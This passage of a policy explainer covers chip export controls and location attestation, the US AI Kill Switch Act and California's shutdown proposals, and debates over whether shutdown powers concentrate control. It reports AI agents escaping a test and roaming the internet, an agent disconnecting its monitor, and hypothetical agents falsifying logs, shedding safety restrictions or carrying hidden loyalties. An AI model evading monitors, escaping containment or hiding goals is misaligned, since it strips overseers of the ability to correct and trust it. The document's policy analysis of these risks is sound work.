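Newsom also asked officials to recommend ways for companies that sell to the state to explain how they prevent misuse of their technology, including unlawful surveillance. California may therefore come to favour suppliers with restrictions like those the Pentagon objected to.

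### China's questions about the H20

A buyer of AI chips has the whole product in its own building and may never need to contact the maker again, but it cannot easily check what the product does. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs built-in software, called firmware, that usually only the maker can change.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to comply with US export rules. The US government stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence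 that the H20 contained tracking or remote-shutdown technology.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a broader argument against kill switches. He wrote that a permanent switch outside the owner's control would help hackers and hostile governments, because anyone who found a way to use it could stop the chips. He distinguished such a switch from services that find or wipe a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

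Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government planned to hold spare keys that would let it decrypt messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without letting the government read the messages. The government eventually abandoned the plan.

The Clipper chip is good evidence that a control of this kind can fail, but weaker evidence that outsiders would take one over, since Blaze's method let users escape the government's access without letting strangers use that access. Stryker's experience supports Reber better, because the hackers used a legitimate remote command. But the owner's consent does not make a switch safe, since Stryker had chosen its management system.

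Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers, and Beijing wanted them to buy more Chinese chips. Nvidia's denial is plausible, since its business would suffer badly everywhere if anyone discovered a secret switch, but outsiders cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden function. A Chinese company could keep its chips off the internet, which would block a remote command but not a timer or another trigger built into the chip.

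### What chip controls are for

American proposals for chip controls have two main aims. One is to catch smugglers who take advanced chips to countries barred from buying them. The other is to limit what a buyer can do with chips it obtained legally, for example by stopping it from training a very powerful model without permission.

| Mechanism | What the chip does | Main aim | Harm if someone misuses it |
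|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Helps show roughly where it is | Detect smuggling | Reveals where a customer keeps its chips |
| Usage limit | Restricts the amount of computing or the number of chips that can work together | Prevent unauthorised large-scale training | Slows or blocks legitimate work |
| Remote disabling | Stops on command | Make smuggled or dangerous chips useless | Shuts down someone else's computers |

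In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined two ways to limit how chips are used. In the first, a chip would need a licence for a set amount of computing, and its owner would need a new one when that ran out. The owner could load the licence by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. In the second, each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of chips. A company could still run ordinary programs on the chips but would struggle to combine thousands of them to train a large model.

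An expiring licence works like a keep-alive signal, so a usage limit enforced this way is close to a kill switch. How close depends on whether the chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out, and on whether the issuer can refuse renewal for reasons unrelated to the licence's original purpose.

### How a location check would work

Satellite navigation works poorly inside a data center, and an owner could feed the chip false signals. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed another way to locate a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

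No signal can travel faster than light. If *t* is the time between question and answer and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between the server and the chip must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

The time is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 kilometres if the signal travels through optical fibre, where it moves at about two thirds of the speed of light. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, even at the speed of light.

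An owner who delays the chip's reply only makes the chip seem farther from the server. To make it seem closer, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another computer near the server. The method is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait, but it could show that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to China.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip might be in the wrong country or the network might be congested. A chip that does not reply at all may be in a smuggler's warehouse, in a secure data center without internet access, or broken. If chips shut down automatically after a failed check, some legitimate owners would lose the use of working chips. If a failed check only leads to an inquiry, the owner can explain or let an inspector in.

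### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. The November 2026 draft allows for inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals are the strictest option, while inspections and company statements would require no new function in the chip.

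None of these options would let the US government switch off a chip. But the version introduced in 2025 also required the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could include disabling them. Fears that tracking would lead to a kill switch therefore had some basis, although the department was only required to study such measures, not to impose them.

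The industry disputes that tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman cosponsoring the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster acknowledged they had put nothing in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

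Both statements could be true, since Nvidia might be able to build a tracking system that nobody has yet tested against smugglers. In December 2025 the company announced software that lets data centers monitor their Nvidia chips. Reuters reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler would leave it out.

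Congress may soon decide on the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering in mid-November as additions to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

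The Chip Security Act is probably in the defence bill too. In early December, Senator Jim Banks named Tom Cotton, the act's Senate sponsor, among colleagues whose export-control legislation was "baked into that bill", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill, and its final text could differ from the November draft.

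### Whether a chip can prove its own state

Location checks and usage limits both depend on attestation, in which a device uses a secret key to prove what it is and what software it is running. Attestation normally protects a computer's renter from attackers, including the company that owns the machine. A smuggler who has the chip on a workbench and can spend months attacking it is much harder to defend against.

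In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected modes of recent server processors from Intel and AMD. With physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted the processors' attestation keys, which let them make an unprotected machine appear protected. They could also undermine Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips, because it relies partly on the processor beside the chip. Intel and AMD said their protections did not cover physical attacks of this kind.

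The researchers did not attack a location check, and a key stored entirely inside an AI chip may be harder to extract. But designers of a control on smuggled chips still have to account for physical attacks, because the people most likely to attack it have the chips.

Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who proposed an "operating license" for chips in a 2024 paper from the Center for a New American Security, argued that chip controls need neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors. They said many of the necessary parts already exist in commercial chips but need strengthening before anyone relies on them against a determined opponent. Their suggestions included firmware that owners cannot replace with an older, flawed version, and packaging that shows signs of tampering. They also wanted governments to fund research and introduce the controls in stages.

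Chip firmware that the owner cannot change or inspect is harder for a smuggler to defeat, but it also prevents an honest customer from confirming that the chip has no hidden off switch. Letting independent experts examine the design would help, although the customer would still have to trust that the factory built the chip to that design.

A stolen key would also probably do more damage in a system that disables chips than in one that tracks them. If each chip has its own tracking key, a smuggler who extracts one can hide the location of only that chip and must repeat the work for the next. Remote disabling would probably depend on a few keys that authorise commands to many chips. Someone who stole one of those could shut down data centers whose operators had done nothing wrong, without physical access to the chips.

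## Laws that would let governments order an AI shutdown

AI companies can already switch off the models they run themselves, but no American law requires them to keep that ability. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require it and would let the federal government order companies to switch their models off. California's governor has recommended similar powers for the state. Neither proposal had become law by late November 2026.

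### The shutdown that relied on export law

The US government has already caused one shutdown without such a law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic withdrew the models completely because it could not check the nationality of so many users, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

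Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the Commerce Department's use of export law as awkward. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. The bill includes that requirement, but its more contentious half concerns who may order a shutdown.

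In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier ask who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. They consider the answers "dangerously unclear". The Kill Switch Act names an official who could give the order but is much vaguer about what would justify it.

### Which companies the bill would cover

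Lieu's office published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others online or in a similar way, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

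If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the developer of a new model might escape the rules because the model earned nothing the previous year. This gap would cover the first months after release, when people know least about the model's dangers. A company that only publishes models for download may also fall outside the law, though it could not switch off other people's copies anyway.

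The bill's definition depends on who operates a system, so a cloud company that earns enough from running someone else's model could have to follow the bill, even though the sponsors describe it as a rule for developers.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA's director, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law taking effect and then every year. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the risks to national security and any other factors it thought relevant. DHS could use this power to close the gaps, but it could also extend the law to many more companies.

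### What companies would have to be able to do

DHS would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring each company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

Under the draft, DHS must also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In their announcement, the sponsors describe the ability to slow a system down as a firm requirement, but the draft only requires DHS to consider it. The difference could matter to a hospital that relies on a model, since an older version would usually be better than none.

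The draft makes no exception for copies of a model that its company cannot reach, such as Claude on the Pentagon's systems. If DHS applied the rules strictly to them, Anthropic might have to add the remote off switch that the Pentagon said it feared. DHS could presumably exempt closed government networks, but the draft does not require it to.

### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

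| Covered incident | Minimum harm | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | None | An employee blocks the command |
| Unintended conduct by the system that causes serious harm | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | An agent working for a utility cuts off a city's power |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | None | An agent falsifies its logs |
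| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | None | An agent removes its own safety restrictions |

Only one of the four requires any harm. This makes sense if the aim is to act before a disaster, because an agent that hides its actions from a monitor may do serious damage later. But it also means that a government could issue an emergency order after a minor event. For example, the October incident in which an OpenAI agent removed its connection to a monitor might count as a loss of control, even though nobody has reported any resulting damage.

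None of this applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Without this exemption, developers might have to report many of their own safety tests, and some would probably test less.

The exemption makes it doubtful that the law would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents escaped. It could also argue that the rules extend to OpenAI's unreleased models because its other products make it a covered company. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still looking for answers to the test, and that the law covers only systems a company sells.

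The draft also does not clearly cover the sponsors' other example, the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted. The sponsors say those models had dangerously advanced hacking abilities. But a dangerous ability is not on the draft's list of covered incidents, so DHS would have had to wait until one of the models did something that is.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. This is slow for an emergency power, but DHS could learn of an incident sooner from a victim or the press and then use its power to demand documents and testimony.

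### Emergency orders and fines

After an incident, DHS could order the company to take any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what happened, from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. It would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

The company would also have to save the model and its activity records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. Saving the model would make a shutdown reversible and let investigators examine what went wrong.

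A company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. DHS would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either fine.

How much the fine would hurt a company depends on its size. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A company with revenue of $50 billion earns about $137 million a day and might lose more by shutting down than by paying. If it disobeyed, DHS could ask the attorney general to sue, and ignoring a court order would risk much more than the fine.

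### How a company could appeal

Suppose DHS orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask DHS to reconsider, but the system has to stay off in the meantime. DHS then has five days to decide. If it has not answered by the following Monday, the request fails automatically.

Keeping the order in force during this week stops a company from running a dangerous system for several more days just by filing a request. Treating silence as a refusal prevents DHS from keeping the company waiting indefinitely. But DHS could reject a request without explaining why, and a mistaken order could easily last a week.

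The company can also challenge the order within 60 days in the federal appeals court in Washington. The draft does not require the company to ask DHS to reconsider first. It also sets no deadline for the judges, who could take months, as the same court did over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Courts can sometimes suspend a government order while they consider a case, and the draft does not prevent this.

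Only the company may use this procedure. A hospital or an airline that depends on the model would have to persuade the company to appeal, or find another legal basis for a challenge.

### The draft and the bill as introduced

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill ten days after the date on the draft. It kept the draft's official title, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record of H.R. 9917. Published summaries also match the draft closely. Broadband Breakfast lists the same revenue and computing thresholds, 15-day reporting deadline, testing exemption and maximum fines. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, describes the same appeal process.

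The introduced bill probably has no requirement to secure the shutdown capability. The draft has none, and neither summary mentions one, although summaries can leave out details.

### Would the switch be secure?

The draft requires companies to have a kill switch but not to protect it from unauthorised use. Companies would not have to check the identity of whoever uses the switch, require a second person's approval, keep a record of each use or test the switch regularly.

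After the attack on Stryker, CISA recommended requiring a second person's approval for device wipes, and it might include similar requirements in its rules for AI companies. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, and these could cover security. But the mandatory rules are due 90 days earlier, so some companies might build their switches before the standards come out.

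The list of covered incidents has a related gap. It includes interference with a lawful shutdown (a failure on demand) but omits an unlawful shutdown (a malicious false trip). If a former employee switched off a model that hospitals were using, this law would apparently not require the company to report it to DHS, because the AI system itself was not at fault.

Under the draft, a technical defect that would otherwise break the law is also not a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies some reason to look for defects, since they can fix what they find without a penalty. But a company might also escape punishment this way if a defect made its switch fail in a real emergency.

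Under the bill, the company's staff would carry out each shutdown order, and the government would not have a switch of its own. A hacker who broke into DHS could not stop a model directly, so they would have to send the company a convincing false order. The draft does not explain how staff should check that an order is genuine, and the threat of a $20 million daily fine might lead them to rush the check.

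### What would limit a mistaken or political order?

The main limits are that an incident must have occurred and that the response must be proportionate. These would make it hard to justify shutting down a model merely because its developer had criticised the government. DHS would also have to send Congress a report on each order, naming the company and explaining the decision.

These limits are weaker than they may look. The draft does not specify how much evidence DHS needs to decide that an incident has occurred. The category of unintended goals is also so broad that officials could probably find an example at most large AI companies, as OpenAI's October incidents suggest.

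Under the draft bill, only the homeland security secretary decides whether to issue an order, and no one outside DHS has to approve it. The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence can advise against an order but cannot block it, although Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, writes that the bill would authorise all three officials to step in.

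An order could also require a company to suspend any account that DHS identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. DHS could not do this without a covered incident, and the suspension would have to be proportionate to that incident. Someone who had nothing to do with the incident could still lose access because officials thought they might break a company's rules.

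Orders have no expiry date, so a shutdown could continue after the danger had passed unless DHS lifted it or a court intervened. DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the draft does not repeat this duty for emergency orders. A shutdown that closed hospitals could reasonably be considered disproportionate, but the company might have to argue this after the shutdown had already happened.

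Outsiders might also struggle to judge whether an order was justified. The report to Congress has no deadline, and DHS does not have to publish it. Non-public information that companies give DHS would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This exemption could hide weak evidence for an order, although some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help others repeat it.

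The bill would still improve on the June order in some respects, because it sets out a procedure and requires a proportionate response. But the draft does not say that the new power replaces older ones, so officials who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could try export law again.

### Whether a switch is the right thing to require

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead of kill switches. Giella reports that he dismissed the debate about kill switches on the grounds that AI systems do not yet take over computers by themselves and resist being shut down.

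The first part of this is hard to reconcile with the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it decided to, which supports Gates's view that the ability to shut a system down is not yet the main problem. A law that required only a shutdown switch would not have changed the company's decision to let the test continue after the first warnings.

The Kill Switch Act relies on companies to notice incidents but does not require them to run monitors. Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, comes closer to Gates's approach. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for identifying who built and operates an AI agent, monitoring the agent in real time and revoking its access. Revoking one agent's access would usually disrupt fewer people than shutting down the model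 behind it.

### California's recommendations

On 18 November California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending new state laws. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after Governor Gavin Newsom asked in an executive order, among other things, how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be shut down. The agency's advisers were the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

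California would be able to order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down. The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and release their models. It could limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input.

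Much of the plan concerns what companies must do before an emergency, although headlines such as Johnson (2026), *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, emphasise the shutdown power. These requirements address two weaknesses in the federal draft. Independent testing during training would apply to models that companies have not released, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Someone would also have to verify the shutdown plans, whereas the federal draft does not explicitly require anyone to test a switch before it is needed.

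A verified switch could still be insecure, because a tester might confirm that a model stops on command without checking who else could give the command. Whether California's plan covers that check would depend on the standards the state adopts.

The two proposals also differ in who would do the checking. DHS would audit a company after it had carried out an order, while California is preparing a market of outside reviewers. Newsom's order told state agencies to speed up work under two recent laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and the other creating a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Outside reviewers could bring more expertise than a state agency has, but they would need detailed knowledge of how each company's switch works, which would make them useful targets for an attacker.

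An immediate shutdown order would presumably have to take effect before a court could review it, as under the federal bill. It could also affect users well beyond California because, as with the June order, a company might find it easier to shut a model down everywhere than only for the users the order covered.

### Where the proposals stand

| Measure | What it would do about shutdowns | Status in late November 2026 |
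|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a shutdown capability and let DHS order its use | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to build in a way for people to shut systems down | The Senate blocked it in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Create standards for monitoring agents and revoking their access | Introduced in the House |
| California's recommendations | Require verified shutdown plans and let the state order an immediate shutdown | Not yet law |

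Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January. If it does not, the bill will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Its prospects might then be better, since Democrats won both chambers in November and chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post in the House. PRIA lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, only two of them Republicans. Giella reports that President Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the two parties sometimes cooperate.

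Congress could also restrict what California does. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new rules on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would affect much of California's plan, though those three areas do not obviously include emergency shutdown orders. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws offering people more protection than the federal one. Lieu also opposes using federal standards to prevent states from going further.

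California's legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will probably decide whether to sign or veto any such bill.

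## Whether shutdown powers concentrate control

A government that can switch off a dangerous AI system may also be able to switch off one it merely dislikes. Critics fear that officials would use this power against companies that displease them, and that central control over AI would create new dangers. Supporters reply that a few companies already have this power and the public has little say in how they use it.

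Britain had the same argument in September 2026, when members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The government rejected the idea later that month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). Hale's title quotes one objection, that a British switch would do nothing about systems built in the United States.

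### Could officials punish critics and rivals?

An official could shut down one company's model and spare another that had behaved just as badly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this worry some basis. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes that a federal judge found the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In September 2026, however, an appeals court upheld a separate designation that it had refused to pause in April.

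Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the Pentagon's action as a worrying example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They ask supporters of strong state powers over AI where they would stop, and whether they would ban models that anyone can download, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers may move. If supporters can't name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for such powers to grow as AI improves.

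Supporters can answer that the government acted against Anthropic without a shutdown law. It used procurement rules and export controls, which it will keep whether or not Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act. A law with defined conditions and a right of appeal might be safer than improvising with existing powers, provided officials could not still use those powers to avoid the law's limits.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The June 2026 export order did all three, since the executive branch acted alone to restrict a company because of what others might do with its models. The Kill Switch Act would be less extraordinary, because Congress would have approved the procedure and an order would have to follow an incident involving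 the company's own system. But most of the incidents the Act lists require no actual harm, and one official would still make the decision.

Companies might also use a public power against their competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of advanced models and argued that the government should be able to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Strict rules tend to favour companies that can afford to comply, though Anthropic would be subject to them too.

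### Single points of failure

Narayanan and Kapoor make their broader case against central control in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and they worry more about people misusing it than about AI escaping human control. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning downloadable models.

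They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures. The limits would also leave fewer companies in the market. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI in a few hands may neglect its other defences and suffer badly when someone steals or copies a model.

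Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They would usually place control at the lowest practical level, with the people and businesses that use AI rather than with the developer or the government. Their 2026 examples included helping hospitals and schools find their own security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

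This criticism applies only partly to kill switches. A kill switch stops a particular system without preventing anyone from building another, so it need not reduce the number of developers. A business that halts its own misbehaving agent is exercising control at the low level that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Their objection applies more strongly to a central system that would let one office stop every major model, because a mistake or break-in there could affect all the products that depend on those models.

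Resilience can reduce the damage from an AI agent that is attacking hospitals, but somebody still has to stop the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that central control might help contain a superintelligent system, and they call the tension between it and resilience "inescapable". They consider the danger from such a system speculative, partly because they expect an organisation to shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves in early use. OpenAI's slow response before the Hugging Face breach is evidence against that expectation, although the model mainly responsible was a research prototype rather than a product.

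### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

A more drastic fear is that the people who control advanced AI could use it to overthrow a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (*AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025) examine how this might happen once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt it.

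Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. One danger is that a leader could replace them with AI systems openly loyal to one person. A second is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the public but works for someone else. A chief executive could order a company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. The armed forces might eventually buy robots that obeyed the executive. A third danger is exclusive access to advanced AI, which would give a few people much better advice and weapons than everyone else.

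A secret loyalty could be hard to find. Davidson and colleagues point out that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. Teams that could see the model's training data found it, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

Many of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose divide power. Different teams would handle different stages of training, several people would review the code, and security would have to withstand even the company's most senior executives. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier. Davidson and colleagues also advise against merging the leading AI companies into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. It would be a single point of failure, and nobody outside it would have the expertise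 to check its systems for secret loyalties.

This argument gives reasons both for and against shutdown powers. Davidson and colleagues want contracts that let both companies and governments veto especially dangerous projects, which is a power to stop them. They also hope that AI systems from competing companies could monitor one another, but a president who could switch off every company's AI except one would remove that protection. A shutdown switch is also of little use against a secret loyalty that nobody has noticed.

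Their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025. Two of the three dangers also require governments and armies to rely heavily on that AI. They admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. But they think some would-be coup leaders would act only if seizing power looked easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

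### Does a public switch add a check on companies?

Several people who build or regulate AI think leaving the switch to companies is the greater risk. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. In a BBC interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline, Clark said the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Tom Kean Jr, the Republican congressman who introduced the AI Emergency Button Act in the House, considers it "essential that humans remain in control" (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

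The campaign group ControlAI argues that governments should have kill switches of their own. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes an emergency in which a regulator has to stop several companies' systems at once. It also describes a hypothetical developer that notices a serious problem in a competitor's system and loses hours or days trying to reach the right people. A company also has a commercial reason not to shut down its own system, as RAND's Michael Vermeer noted.

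But a public switch would help only when a company fails to stop a dangerous system. If either the company or the government can stop a system, a dangerous one keeps running only if both fail to act. However, a mistake or bad faith by either can also stop a useful system. The power to order a stop would not let the government make a company restore a service it had wrongly withdrawn.

The two switch-holders would not be fully independent either. The government would often learn about an emergency from the company and need the company's staff to carry out a shutdown order. If those staff misunderstood the danger, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, officials might well misunderstand it too.

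### The power to stop and the power to direct

Stopping a system is a much narrower power than directing it. Someone who controls only an off switch can ground a fleet of military drones but cannot send it to surround the parliament. The coup scenarios mostly depend on directing AI, so a law that allowed only complete shutdowns would give a would-be dictator far less power than control of the models would.

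A threat to shut down an AI system can influence how its owner behaves. If an official hinted at shutting down a company's chatbot, the company might change what the chatbot tells users about an election to avoid losing millions of dollars a day. The official would not need to issue an order, so the company would have nothing to appeal. Someone with the power to shut down several models could also decide which one people use by switching off the others.

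Stopping a model also becomes harder to distinguish from directing it as orders become more precise. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive intervention, and blocking one function of a model does far less damage, including to bystanders, than shutting it down. But an official who can choose which functions to block, and for which users, has more influence over what the model does than one who can only shut it down completely.

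### Is having no switch worse?

Supporters also argue that a government without a shutdown power might be helpless in an emergency. An August 2026 article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days and that a human who did the same would have committed a felony.

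Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system. The researchers think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies involved refused to help, the government would realistically have to go to court first, and even then cutting grid power would be a weak fallback.

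Critics reply that a legal power may not solve this problem. TechRound calls a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control". A government with such a switch might accept the risk of abuse without gaining much safety, especially against copies running abroad or on private computers. This is a reason to test a switch before giving anyone the authority to use it, but a working switch could still be useful against models in a company's own data centers.

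### How governments have used internet shutdowns

No government has used an AI shutdown power often enough to show how officials tend to behave, but many have cut off the internet. Access Now, a digital rights group, counts these shutdowns each year with a coalition of other organisations. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and the most since the count began in 2016.

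| Context | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 125 | 14 | Myanmar's military cut phone and internet services in Tamu township while it bombed nearby towns |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | Togo slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Tanzania cut off the whole country for five days during a deadly crackdown |
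| School and university exams | 11 | 6 | Iraq cut access nationwide 36 times during exam periods |

The categories overlap, and six of the election shutdowns also appear under protests. The exam figure understates the disruption because Access Now counts each exam period once, no matter how many times the internet is shut off.

When governments explained a shutdown during protests, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these protests were against the government or led by its opponents. They publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. India, whose law requires publication, was an exception. Governments said the exam shutdowns were meant to prevent cheating. Rosson and Anthonio also found that 70 shutdowns coincided with serious human rights abuses, such as killings by security forces.

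This record strongly supports the worry about political misuse. A government can benefit from silencing people online for a few days before or after a vote, even without controlling what they write. Temporary measures can also last, and 75 of the shutdowns continued into 2026. Legal rules offer limited protection, since India had 65 shutdowns despite its publication requirement. In 2025, a West African court ruled an earlier shutdown in Senegal unlawful, but it could not restore the access people had already lost.

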